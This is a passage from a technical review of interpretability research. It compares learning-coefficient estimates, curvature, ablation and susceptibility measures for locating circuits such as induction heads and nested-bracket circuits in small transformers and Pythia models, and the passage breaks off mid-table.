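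The curves measured against the one-layer model diverge in LM3, before the composition scores begin to rise in LM4. The researchers propose that heads in both layers store simple multigrams independently until about the end of LM3. In their account, the first-layer heads then begin to lose some of these multigrams and take on a supporting role, while the second-layer heads specialize in more complex patterns such as nested brackets. The timing fits this explanation, but the first-layer heads could also have lost simple multigrams for another reason, such as second-layer heads learning to predict them, and only later become useful for something else.

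### What the circuit rests on

In the version published at a 2025 conference, Wang and colleagues describe the multigram circuit as previously unidentified, and they believe it is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural text. Hoogland went further in his conversation with Filan, saying that it appears to be as fundamental as the induction circuit. But there is much less evidence for the multigram circuit than for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues studied induction heads in 34 transformers, while the path patching and composition scores for the multigram circuit come from one training run of one small model, and the patching covers only one second-layer head and one kind of pattern.

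In the three additional runs, the coefficients of the multigram heads also begin to fall after LM2, which is the signal that started the search. This makes it more likely that the circuit recurs too, but a head's coefficient can fall for several reasons. A much better test would be to identify the bracket heads in each run and then repeat the path patching.

The patching also intervenes on saved checkpoints, so it shows that a finished network uses a connection but not whether the network had to go through the earlier changes to build it. Experiments during training could address this. One could freeze the first-layer multigram heads at the end of LM3, so that they keep their simple multigrams, and train the rest of the network as before. If 1:5 still learned to close nested brackets, the loss of simple multigrams in the first layer would not be a necessary step. One could also prevent 1:5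 from reading the first-layer heads and see whether those heads lose their simple multigrams anyway.

A third possibility is to change the training text. *Patterning* (2026) does this for induction, with models trained on text in which induction patterns are amplified or repressed. The corresponding experiment for the multigram circuit would remove nested brackets and quotations from the training text but keep simple ones. If nesting helps drive the change, the coefficients of LM3's first-layer heads, measured against the one-layer model, should then fall less. If they fell just as much, the brackets would be only one use of a circuit that forms for other reasons.

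## What the coefficient adds to curvature and ablation

Wang and colleagues used 800 sampling steps to estimate the coefficient of one head at one checkpoint. Researchers already had two simpler measures, the curvature of the loss and ablation. If these rank the heads the same way and give the same curves over training, estimating the coefficient takes extra work and provides no new information.

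### Curvature and ablation in the two-layer model

Wang and colleagues compared the coefficient with three measures of curvature, including the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the curvatures over all directions. The Hessian trace shows some of the stage boundaries when computed for the whole model, and separates the groups of heads when computed for single heads. It rises and falls with the coefficient in stages LM1, LM2 and LM5, but less reliably in LM3 and LM4, when the induction mechanism forms. They also found the Hessian trace harder to interpret in some cases. The trace of the Fisher information matrix largely agrees with the Hessian trace, but their way of estimating it adds noise.

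The remaining measure, the rank of the Hessian, is in theory the closest of the three to the coefficient, but its estimates were unreliable and did not clearly reflect the stages.

Some of the agreement with the Hessian trace follows from the estimator, because the estimate for a head with only shallow directions is nearly proportional to the trace. But a direction with curvature 100 adds 100 to the trace and, with exact sampling, less than 0.5 to the estimate. So if a few steep directions appear in a head, its trace can jump while its estimated coefficient barely changes. This might explain the mismatch in LM3 and LM4. Testing this would require measuring the individual curvatures within each head.

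Ablation ranks the heads of the finished model at least as well as the coefficient does. Resampling ablation, which replaces a head's output with its output on some other text, puts the heads in nearly the same order as their final coefficients. Ablation also works at any checkpoint and on any text. Some of the study's best evidence, such as the timing of the two induction heads and the migration of "ago", came from ablations at particular checkpoints.

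The method's inventors made these comparisons themselves. In the overview of their appendices, they write that the coefficient "consistently outperforms" the Hessian-based measures, but in the appendix itself they call the measures complementary and acknowledge that the Hessian trace identifies similar stages. A more basic problem is that there is no independent way to know how much each head's weights matter in the two-layer model, so when two measures disagree, we can't tell which is right.

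### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues designed a test around such an account. They first used interventions alone to work out how a larger model, Pythia-1B, performs a simple task. They then measured the geometry around each component's weights and compared it with that account throughout training. Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, which makes 144 components. It has 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000.

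The task is to close nested brackets. After the prefix "Brackets:", the model reads a string of brackets of four types, nested up to 16 deep. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, Ji and colleagues check whether the model gives the highest probability to the right one, the one that matches the most recent bracket still open. A program can solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the end of a list and removing the last entry at each closing bracket. The contents of the stack are exactly determined at every position, so researchers can look for them inside the network.

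By the end of training, Pythia-1B predicts the right closing bracket at only 59.5% of the 5,475 scored positions. In 77% of the errors, it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually a legal continuation, rather than the wrong type of closing bracket. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first at 86% of positions.

To find the circuit, the researchers set each component's output to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one declined. They also started from an ablated model and restored components until it recovered 80% of that preference. Attention patterns, path patching and linear probes then suggested a role for each component. (A linear probe tries to read a variable, such as the nesting depth, from the network's vectors.) The resulting circuit has 26 components in five stages:

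1. The first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads encode the tokens.
2. Five MLPs and three heads in the following layers update a record of the stack.
3. Five later heads read which type of bracket has to close.
4. The twelfth layer's MLP turns this type into a closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

Further interventions support these roles. The researchers identified the directions in the network's vectors that encode the stack and removed them from the outputs of the second-stage components. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. But when the researchers let the main components write only the variables they had identified, the model kept 76% of its preference for the right bracket, so the rest depends on something they did not identify.

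As in the two-layer model, the components responsible for a task changed during training. On strings with two types of bracket, head 7:4 contributed at step 1,000, while head 7:5 contributed most at step 3,000. By step 32,000, removing either head improved the score, while head 7:2 still contributed positively. A useful measure of the geometry should track changes like these.

### Separating curvature from the rest of the estimate

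Ji and colleagues measure loss as the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which avoids the problem with slopes that Cai analysed. They move all of a component's weights at random, each by a typical amount of r times the typical weight in its matrix at the end of training. Over many such moves, the loss follows

average loss ≈ A · r² + B · r⁴

Odd powers of r drop out because every move is as likely as its opposite. A is half the Fisher trace, which is the trace of the component's Fisher matrix and equals the sum of its curvatures. B, the quartic coefficient, is positive if the loss rises faster than a parabola and negative if it levels off. For a single weight with loss ½w² + cw⁴, A is ½ and B is 3c.

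Evaluating the same random directions at r and at r/2 separates the two parts. Four times the average loss at r/2 has the same r² term as the average loss at r, so subtracting it from the average loss at r cancels the curvature term exactly and leaves ¾ · B · r⁴.

The curvatures also determine the quadratic part of the coefficient estimate, through the soft count described earlier. The value of s, the inverse temperature times r², determines which directions count. At small s the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, and at large s every direction with a curvature well above 1/s adds about one half. Ji and colleagues use s = 1,000,000 for what this report calls the direction count.

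They keep only the moves that preserve the model's predictions. The divergence may be at most 0.02, the loss may change by at most 0.1, the accuracy may change by at most two percentage points, and no matrix may move by more than half its typical weight.

Within these limits, the parabola predicts the average loss at r = 0.025 to within 0.04% for the typical component. At s = 10,000, the quartic part typically makes up about 0.03% of the coefficient estimate. So for draws that preserve Pythia-1B's predictions, the estimate is a summary of the curvatures, and the higher-order information it captures about the loss is negligible. Wang and colleagues argue that this higher-order information gives the coefficient an advantage over Hessian-based measures.

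The estimate also keeps rising with s. Each tenfold increase in s multiplies it by about four as s approaches a million, and by seven to eight beyond that. The curvatures range continuously from large to tiny, so the number of constrained directions depends on how small an effect one counts. If the data instead clearly constrained some directions and left the others free, the estimate would level off once it included all the constrained ones. If the two-layer model's curvatures are also spread continuously, that would explain why its Hessian rank was so hard to estimate.

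### Agreement at the end of training

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components by coefficient estimate and, separately, by how much the predictions changed when they set each component's output to zero. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.80 among the 16 MLPs and 0.51 among the 128 heads.

These estimates use s = 10, where they are almost proportional to the Fisher trace. The two rank the components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. The 0.64 is therefore a result about curvature, and the Fisher trace alone would give nearly the same number.

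On brackets in natural text, the correlation falls to 0.16, and among the heads alone it is −0.18. This is a serious drop, because such a measure is meant to work where nobody has mapped the circuit. The evidence is thin, though, since the natural text has only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic set. The circuit also operates on natural text, where removing the stack directions lowers accuracy on the brackets from 83.6% to 58.2%.

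The drop also depends on the units in which the weights move. As a control, the researchers moved every weight by the same typical amount, instead of in proportion to the weights in its matrix. The correlation with ablation was then 0.86 on synthetic brackets and 0.56 on natural ones. The control also changed the overall size of the moves, so it does not isolate the effect of the units. But the tether that Wang and colleagues use treats all weights alike, which makes their estimates closer to the control than to the main measurement. The two versions' component rankings correlate at only 0.72 on synthetic brackets, and the theory does not show which version to prefer at a finite tolerance.

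### Agreement over the course of training

For a developmental method, it matters more whether a component's geometry and its causal effect change at the same time. The two could correlate simply because both drift over training, so Ji and colleagues compared their changes from one checkpoint to the next, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step.

The table gives each measure's median correlation with changes in the ablation effect. The last column pairs each component's measure with the median ablation effect of all 144 components instead of its own. The figures for the direction count and the gain Fisher also adjust for the Fisher trace, so they show what these measures add to the trace.

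| Measure | All 144 components | The 26 in the circuit | The 118 others | Paired with the model-wide median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Direction count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace mostly tracks changes in the whole model, which limits its use for seeing when that component's mechanism formed. The trace correlates positively with the component's own ablation effect for 97% of components, but it follows the model-wide median about as closely. Pairing each trace with the ablation effect of a random other component still gave a correlation of 0.26. The traces of different components also rise and fall together, with a median rank correlation of 0.91 between pairs, compared with 0.47 for ablation effects. Some of the link is specific to the component, because for 82% of components,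 the trace correlates more strongly with the component's own ablation effect than it typically does with those of others.

The direction count is much more specific to the component, but for components in the circuit it provides almost no information beyond the trace. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important mainly by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. If a direction's curvature rises from 0.01 to 1, its contribution to the trace grows a hundredfold, but its contribution to the direction count stays at almost exactly one half.

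The exact coefficient ignores steepness in the same way. The closer an estimate is to it, the less the estimate changes when an existing mechanism becomes stronger. Researchers looking for a network's most important parts will usually want a measure that responds to that strengthening.

The gain Fisher is the curvature along the direction that scales a component's whole output. If the output changes by a small fraction g, the divergence is about ½g² times the gain Fisher. Setting the output to zero means taking g = −1, so the gain Fisher in effect measures a very small ablation. Its correlation with the ablation effect is 0.97, so small and complete ablations mostly agree. After adjustment for the gain Fisher, the Fisher trace has almost no association with the ablation effect, at 0.02 for levels and 0.07 for changes. Ji and colleagues recommend the gain Fisher as a measure of a component's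 role because it does not require choosing a replacement for the output.

Ablation is not a perfect standard either, because its result depends on what replaces the removed output. When the researchers set the outputs of all eight first-layer heads to zero, the preference for the right bracket on synthetic strings fell by 1.78, from 3.56. When they replaced each output with its average at the same position, the preference fell by only 0.14. On natural text, the drops were 2.28 with zeros and 1.69 with averages. Much of what these heads supply on synthetic strings is therefore the same from one string to the next, and their importance depends on whether we count that constant part.

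### Why a component's curvature changes

Ji and colleagues built hybrid networks from pairs of checkpoints to measure how much of the change in a component's Fisher trace comes from elsewhere in the network. They divided the weights into the component's own, those in earlier layers, and the rest, which are mostly in later layers. Taking each group from one checkpoint or the other gives eight networks, and comparing the component's Fisher trace across them shows how much of the change each group accounts for.

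The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, the earlier layers for 35% and the remaining weights for 44%. Late in training, the traces of most components rose, and changes in the earlier layers accounted for all of this rise. Changes in the component's own weights alone would have lowered its trace.

The units also affect the shape of a curve. In units of the final weights, the trace of head 7:4 halves between step 0 and step 8,000, then doubles by the end of training. In units of the current weights, it rises at each of the six reported checkpoints and ends at least twenty times higher than it started. The weights grow during training, so at the beginning a change of fixed size is larger relative to them. Wang and colleagues use the same absolute tether at every checkpoint, which is similar to using fixed units in this respect. Their choice is reasonable, but a different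 one could have made the curve for the same head fall where theirs rises.

None of this shows that the bends in the two-layer model come from elsewhere in that network. The same hybrid method could test whether they do. For example, one could put the weights of head 0:7 from step 50,000 into the network from step 8,500 and estimate the coefficient again.

### Heads that can replace each other

The eight first-layer heads are an example of several components doing the same job. At step 32,000, setting all eight outputs to zero lowers the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80. The drops from ablating each head separately sum to only 0.08, or 0.46 ignoring signs, because the remaining heads compensate for the missing one. By the end of training, the joint drop is 1.56 and the separate drops sum to 1.33, so most of this redundancy has disappeared.

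Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces have a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of ablating each head alone, but only 0.03 with changes in the effect of ablating them together. Adding up the traces therefore doesn't show how much the model relied on the heads as a group.

Ji and colleagues also compared a single coefficient for the whole group with the sum for its members at three checkpoints.

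| Step | Estimate for the group | Sum of the eight estimates | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 2% |
| 32,000 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2% |
| 143,000 | 3.90 | 4.14 | 6% |

The group's estimate is lower than the sum of the heads' estimates, as the inequality for quadratic losses requires. But the shortfall is largest at the end of training, when ablation shows little redundancy, and small at step 32,000, when redundancy is strong. One reason is probably the setting s = 10, which makes the estimate nearly proportional to the trace, and a group's trace always equals the sum of its members' traces. With a larger s, the estimate would be more sensitive to constraints that the heads share. However, redundancy of the a + b − ab kind does not affect the curvature at any setting.

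For pairs of components, Ji and colleagues tried a measure that goes beyond curvature. It describes how much changing one component alters the network's response to changing the other. They correlated it over training with the part of the joint ablation effect that the separate ablations and curvature do not explain. On three new batches of strings, the median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for 43 pairs from the circuit and about 0.05 for 43 matched control pairs. The difference held on every batch, but the relation is weak. Someone who did not already know the circuit would also have to test 10,296 pairs.

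### Draws that leave the neighbourhood

The results so far come from moves that preserve the model's predictions. Ji and colleagues also ran SGLD, the sampler that earlier studies used, on every component at all 154 checkpoints. The chains moved the weights much too far. In a sample of 24 cases, a weight typically ended up almost five times the size of a typical weight in its matrix away from its starting value. At the final checkpoint, with all weights free to move, the loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.8 of a model that guesses uniformly among its 50,304 tokens.

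These chains had almost no tether, so the researchers repeated the 24 cases with the devinterp library's standard settings, including a tether strength of 100. The typical displacement was still three or seven times the typical weight, depending on the step size, and none of the 48 chains stayed within the limits. The estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases because the sampler's gradient steps had in effect continued to train the model on the bracket strings, which lowered the average loss below the checkpoint's.

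A stronger tether only partly solves the problem. Keeping the displacement to 5% of the typical weight takes a tether strength of about 700,000. At that strength the loss gradient has almost no influence, so the draws are just random points around the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues conclude that one has to discard the draws that leave the neighbourhood, because tuning the sampler cannot keep them inside.

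The estimates from large moves still carried some information. Over training, they followed the network's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket (correlation 0.46 after the usual adjustments), which none of the local measures did. But the correlation between changes from one checkpoint to the next was only 0.02, so the two shared a slow trend and did not move together step by step. The estimates also followed the quartic coefficient (correlation 0.50) but not the Fisher trace. Large moves reach places where the loss no longer follows the parabola, and the estimates reflect the loss there. Since the quartic coefficient follows a trend shared by the whole model, Ji and colleagues argue that these estimates do not identify a component's role.

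The SGLD estimates also ranked the components in nearly the same order on synthetic and natural brackets, with a median correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.35 for ablation effects. This consistency may mean only that the estimates measure how badly the model breaks when a component's weights move far, regardless of the text.

For the whole model, the SGLD curve was close to an upside-down copy of the loss curve, with a correlation of 0.99. When sampling damages a network so much that its loss always ends up near the same high value, the estimate is roughly a constant times the difference between that value and the checkpoint's loss, so it rises whenever the model improves.

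### Consequences for the two-layer results

Ji and colleagues allow their moves to change the loss by at most 0.1, which gives a rough check on the draws of Wang and colleagues. For most heads of the finished two-layer model, the estimates imply average loss increases of 0.67 to 1.67, so the draws were well outside the region where the predictions stay the same. Wang and colleagues' curves are better understood as the model's response to a sizeable random disturbance of one head's weights, which would help explain why resampling ablation ranks the heads similarly.

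The coefficient does not simply rise as the loss falls, however. In stage LM3, the two-layer model's loss fell by 0.18. At the nβ of 23 that Hoogland and colleagues used, the whole model's coefficient would have risen by about 4 if the disturbed loss had stayed constant, but it fell by 1.57. The sampler's tether also takes effect within about ten steps at the settings of the head-by-head study, while in the Pythia-1B chains it had hardly begun to act after 160 steps at the smaller standard step size. The finding that SGLD moved Pythia's weights by several times their typical size therefore does not directly apply to the head-by-head study.

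The evidence that did not rely on the sampler, including the ablation of each induction head, the path patching on nested brackets and the composition scores, is unaffected. The clusters of curves also still match the types of heads, but this match needs a different explanation if the estimates do not reflect the exact coefficients. Heads that do similar work may respond to disturbance in similar ways and at similar times.

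Ji and colleagues' study is a single preprint on one model, and its main results concern a synthetic task that the model had only partly learned. The researchers repeated the measurements for 33 components on a second set of strings, and the Fisher traces followed almost the same course (rank correlation 0.997). This rules out chance effects of the particular strings but does not show that the result holds on other tasks. The Fisher traces might share a trend because every component was scored on the same narrow skill, or because the base model improved at many things at once.

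The two-layer model is small enough that one could settle much of this by computing all of a head's curvatures directly at each checkpoint. One could then repeat the clustering with the Fisher trace, the direction count and the original SGLD estimates in turn. If the Fisher traces sorted the heads into types as well as the SGLD estimates did, curvature would be enough. If only the SGLD estimates sorted them well, SGLD's large moves would be detecting something absent from the local geometry.

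## Shifting the data to see which components respond

Wang and colleagues' comparison of heads on code and on ordinary text had two weaknesses. The trained weights need not be at a minimum of the loss on code, and every new kind of text needs its own round of sampling. Baker and colleagues reduce both problems by changing the data only slightly. They define a head's susceptibility to code as the rate at which its expected loss would change if the training text contained a little more code. The term comes from magnetic susceptibility, which measures how strongly a material's magnetization responds to a weak field.

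### From two curves to a table

Let q be the training distribution, with loss L, and q′ a probe distribution such as code, with loss L′. Mixing a fraction h of code into the training text gives the loss (1−h)·L + h·L′. The sampler draws weight settings near the trained ones as before, but now it uses the loss of the mixture. Let φ be the rise in the training loss when only the head's weights move, and let ⟨φ⟩_h be its average over the draws. The susceptibility is

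χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h / dh, at h = 0

At h = 0, nβ times ⟨φ⟩ is the usual estimate of the head's weight-refined coefficient. The susceptibility is therefore proportional to the rate at which that estimate initially changes as the sampler's data includes more code, with φ still measured on the training text.

One can compute the derivative without sampling from any mixture. Each setting w has a probability proportional to exp(−nβ·L_h(w)), apart from the tether, so raising h slightly multiplies that probability by a factor that depends on L′(w) − L(w). Settings that do relatively badly on code become rarer, and the others become more common to compensate. Working this through gives

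χ = −Cov(φ, L′ − L)

where the covariance runs over draws made with the training text alone.

This invented example has two heads and four draws for each. Each number is the increase in loss relative to the trained network. For simplicity, both parts of the covariance come from the same draws.

| Draw | Head A, training text | Head A, code | Head B, training text | Head B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
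| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Two heads, A and B, look identical on the training text alone, each with an expected rise in loss of 0.25 at nβ = 30. Disturbing A raises the loss on code twice as much as on ordinary text, while disturbing B raises it half as much. The covariance formula gives −0.0125 for A and +0.00625 for B. Mixing in 10% code would lower A's expected rise to about 0.21, because the extra code constrains its weights more tightly, and increase B's to about 0.27.

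Once the sampler has drawn settings for a head, researchers can reuse them for every probe distribution, because adding another kind of text only requires computing the loss of those settings on it. This produces a table with one row for each kind of text and one column for each head, and researchers can look for structure in the whole table instead of comparing curves in pairs. Baker and colleagues computed such tables for all 384 heads in each of two larger Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, for about $2,000 and $5,000 per checkpoint.

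A small shift also makes it more plausible that the trained weights are still near a minimum of the new loss, so Baker's team used mixtures containing 10% probe text. But most checkpoints are not at a minimum of the loss even on the training text.

The smallest possible probe is a single token y after a single context x. Its susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov(φ, ℓ_xy − L)

where ℓ_xy is the loss on that one prediction. A dataset's susceptibility should equal the average over its tokens, multiplied by the mixing fraction. Baker and colleagues checked this across heads and datasets. The two quantities had a correlation of 0.958, and the slope was 9.8 where a mixture of 10% predicts 10.

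They read a negative value as a sign that the head supports the prediction, which they call expression. In that case, changes to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to make y less probable. They read a positive value as a sign that the head works against the prediction, which they call suppression.

### What the table separated in the two-layer model

Baker and colleagues applied this to the two-layer model from the earlier sections. They took 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, which included legal opinions, patents, mathematics problems, emails and code, and computed each token's susceptibility for all sixteen heads. They then ran principal component analysis separately for each layer. This method finds the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation in a table.

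| Pattern | Share of variation, first layer | Share, second layer | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.34% | 99.14% | All heads alike | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets, against word starts and spaces |
| 2 | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the rest | Repeated sequences against word endings |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.11% | Several heads, including the bracket heads | Closing brackets, less clearly |

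The second pattern is the main result. It is positive for heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 and negative for the other eleven. The five positive heads are exactly the previous-token, current-token and induction heads that earlier studies had identified from attention patterns and ablations. This match in both layers is informative because there are 128 ways to split eight heads by sign. A split by itself means little, since the first pattern weights all heads alike and the second therefore has to be positive for some heads and negative for others.

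The induction circuit also fell on one side in three more training runs, where different heads form the circuit. The patterns barely changed when the researchers redrew the tokens ten times. A separate analysis of whole-dataset susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints again separated the second-layer multigram heads from the induction heads.

The first pattern accounts for nearly everything, and Baker and colleagues interpret it as the model's ability to divide text into words. Part of it may come from the estimator instead. The condition that the rest of the network stays frozen belongs to φ and not to the loss difference, so the estimator uses two sets of draws, one in which only the head moves and one in which all the weights move. Rearranging their formula gives

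χ_xy = −Cov_head(φ, ℓ_xy − L) + ⟨φ⟩_head · (⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_all − ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_head)

The term ⟨ℓ_xy − L⟩_all is the same for all sixteen heads. It measures how badly the model predicts this token, compared with an average token, when every weight is disturbed at once. The end of a word probably needs precise weights and a space probably does not, which would give the same order of tokens as the first pattern. If this explanation is right, the first pattern mostly reflects differences between tokens and tells us almost nothing about the heads. Subtracting the shared term would test this explanation.

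It would also help in interpreting the signs of the susceptibilities. *Patterning* reports that in this model the raw susceptibilities to induction patterns are positive for every head, including the induction heads. Taken literally, this means that the induction heads suppress induction. The results make sense only after standardizing each head's values and comparing heads with each other.

No other method has confirmed the labels of expression and suppression for individual tokens. For two heads on two datasets, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in its loss after ablation. It also had no clear relation to how the heads' outputs directly raise or lower the token's probability. Baker and colleagues take the near-zero correlation as evidence that susceptibilities contain new information, which may be true, but that information has not been checked independently.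 The sampling settings were close to those of the 2024 head-by-head study, with nβ = 30 and a tether of 300, so the draws probably disturb the heads far more than the word "infinitesimal" suggests.

Some of the finer detail looks meaningful. Head 0:0 has positive susceptibility to the token "to" in ordinary English and negative susceptibility to the same token inside the LaTeX command for an arrow, so the value depends on context and cannot reflect only how common the token is.

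### Following the responses over training

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes each token in a sample by sixteen numbers, its susceptibility for each head, and follows these numbers through training in the same two-layer model. It plots the tokens with UMAP, which reduces many dimensions to two or three while trying to keep near neighbours together. The tokens form a long, thin body because the first pattern dominates. At step 900 the different kinds of tokens are hardly separated, and the responses change quickly between then and step 9,000. As the induction circuit forms, tokens that complete a repeated sequence move away from the others and the body thickens.

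The picture also showed a structure nobody had looked for, a "spacing fin" of spaces, newlines and similar tokens that stood out from the body. Tokens in the fin were arranged by how many such tokens came just before them. Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has some machinery for counting spaces. A score designed for a known mechanism, like the one for induction heads, could not have revealed it.

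UMAP can distort distances, so the researchers also plotted each head's average susceptibility to each kind of token and found much the same layout in all four training runs. These checks make it likely that the fin is a real feature of the responses, but they do not show that the model counts or which heads would do the counting.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, moved to Pythia-14M and sorted the tokens without relying on a picture. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens, 60,000 from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They subtracted each token's average over the heads to remove the dominant first pattern, then linked each token to its nearest neighbours. Finally, they searched for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's links that lead outside it.

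The search found 510 groups. One contains the exponent 2 in formulas such as a\*\*2. Others contain the words True and False, the comma between email addresses, and words that introduce a conclusion, like "thus" and "therefore". Some contain a single token in one role. Asterisks used for multiplication are in different groups from asterisks used for emphasis.

The paper also gives a reason to expect such groups. One can write the probabilities of the next token as a large matrix of contexts against tokens and break it into modes, each a pattern linking a set of contexts to a set of continuations. A token's susceptibilities are then a weighted sum, minus a constant,

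χ_xy = Σ s_αβ(xy) · χ_αβ − χ̄

The weights s measure how strongly each pair of modes accounts for y following x, and depend only on the data. The factors χ_αβ measure how strongly the network responds to that pair. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar weights, so they land close together. Tokens also land close together if they differ only in a mode to which the network does not respond. Nobody can compute the modes of real text, so this explains why groups should exist but does not identify which mode a given group reflects.

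Gordon and colleagues checked the groups against the features of sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Half of the groups matched a feature. Because the autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, a match is decent evidence that both methods detect something in the data that both models learned. The unmatched groups could reflect structure that autoencoders miss, or they could have little meaning. The groups also stayed coherent, as measured by conductance, in models of up to 1.4 billion weights.

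These groups do not directly help locate functions inside a network, because they sort the data by how the whole set of heads responds, and their validation concerns tokens, not heads. The 2025 result on the induction circuit is still the clearest case of using such a table to identify the right parts of a network.

### Re-weighting the tokens that engage the induction circuit

All of this evidence comes from watching finished or saved networks. *Patterning* uses the same table to decide how to change the training data, and then trains new networks to see whether the predicted change happens. If χ is the table, a small change dh in the mix of data changes the heads' expected losses by about dμ = χ·dh. To get a desired change, one solves for dh, which gives

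dh = χ⁺ · dμ_target

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a rectangular table has. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target. If the target is one of the table's main patterns across heads, the answer is the matching pattern across tokens. To strengthen the induction circuit, one should therefore give more weight to the tokens at the induction end of the second pattern.

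The researchers first tried simpler changes by hand. In one version of the training text, they collapsed every run of spaces into a single space. The model trained on this version did not form the spacing fin, and the tokens that had made up the fin were spread through the body. This model did slightly worse than the original on ordinary text but almost as well on text without the runs. In another version, they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with random runs of up to 50 brackets. A new fin appeared, ordered by the number of preceding brackets, and the loss on ordinary text hardly changed.

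For the main experiment, they used the finished two-layer model to compute each token's position on the second pattern. During training, they multiplied the loss on tokens below −2, which are strongly on the induction side, by a factor a. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight was interpolated linearly for tokens in between. With a = 4, for example, a token at −1 counted 2.5 times. They trained four models with each of a = 0, 1, 2 and 4. Computing susceptibilities for all the data would have taken too much computation, so they covered about 4,000 steps' worth of text and repeated it for up to about 20,000 steps, well past when the circuit usually forms.

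| Weight a | Induction heads | Average response to induction patterns | Second pattern's share of variation (one model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | About a tenth of the normal size | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | Normal | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier, with stronger scores | Slightly larger, rose sooner | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three | Slightly larger, rose sooner | 2.16% |

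The researchers detected the heads with the tests of Olsson and colleagues, which measure where heads attend and don't involve sampling weights. Previous-token heads changed in a similar way. The main control is the models with a = 1. They were trained on the same repeated text with the same procedure, so neither the repetition nor the shorter training can explain the difference.

In the last column (a = 4), there were more induction heads, but the second pattern's share was below normal. The share is therefore a better indicator of whether a circuit exists than of how strong it is. The drop may also be due to having only one model for each weight.

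As a side effect, the intervention shifted the responses to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets in the models with a = 0. On the original text, the unaltered models had the lowest loss and those with a = 0 the highest, and the loss curves separated around the time the circuit would normally form. The paper plots the loss for only one model of each kind.

### What an intervention adds to a matching curve

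Many things change together while a network trains, as the curvatures of Pythia-1B's components did, so a curve that bends when a skill appears may only be following the common trend. Re-weighting avoids this problem because the researchers fixed the tokens in advance, predicted the direction of the change, and compared models that differed only in the weights given to those tokens. If the second pattern had only coincided with the circuit in the original run, there would be little reason for it to pick out the tokens the circuit depends on in networks trained from other random initializations.

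But this result supports the location of the circuit only indirectly. The table links a set of tokens to a set of heads, and the experiment tests only the choice of tokens. It does not change the heads listed in the table, and other heads may take on their roles in the new models. Almost anyone would also have predicted, without the table, that induction heads fail to form when repeated sequences no longer count towards the loss. *Patterning* does not compare its models with ones whose tokens came from a simple search for repeated pairs, which takes very little compute, or with ones in which an equal number of other tokens lost their weight. The first comparison would show what the susceptibilities contribute, and the second would show how specific the effect is.

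Training the small model takes the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes. Computing the susceptibilities for the re-weighting took about 7.7 billion, some 500 times as many. The researchers expect to reduce this number, for instance by training a second model to predict the susceptibilities.

To test localization, one could start with a pattern whose heads nobody has identified, such as the spacing fin. One could use the table to find the heads that respond most to long runs of spaces, then ablate them in the original model and check whether the loss rises more on those runs than elsewhere. One could also retrain from the same random start on data without those runs and check whether those heads change most.

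### Choosing between two solutions with the same loss

The second experiment in *Patterning* goes beyond strengthening or weakening a circuit. Small transformers learn to classify whether a sequence of up to 40 parentheses is correctly nested. The training data, taken from earlier work by Li and colleagues, leave out every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is badly nested, such as "))((". A model can therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only comparing the number of opening and closing parentheses. Testing a model on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

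Both rules have the same loss, so for a Bayesian learner only the λ log n term separates them. With 200,000 examples, a coefficient lower by 0.5 would favor a rule by about 450 to 1. This suggests looking for data that raise the coefficient of the unwanted solution.

The researchers measured the susceptibility of whole models to 1,024 sequences and looked for those on which the three models closest to the nesting rule differed most from the three closest to counting. One type was correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. Giving these sequences more weight should raise the coefficient of the nesting solution and so favour counting. In the other type, the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differed by two, and the sequence spent much of its length with more parentheses closed than opened. Giving these more weight should favour nesting. Both rules classify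 all of these sequences in the same way, so the new data contain no examples that show which rule is right.

The researchers replaced part of the training data with sequences of each type and trained 100 models on each version.

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences | Change in the coefficient, measured on 15 existing models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | – |
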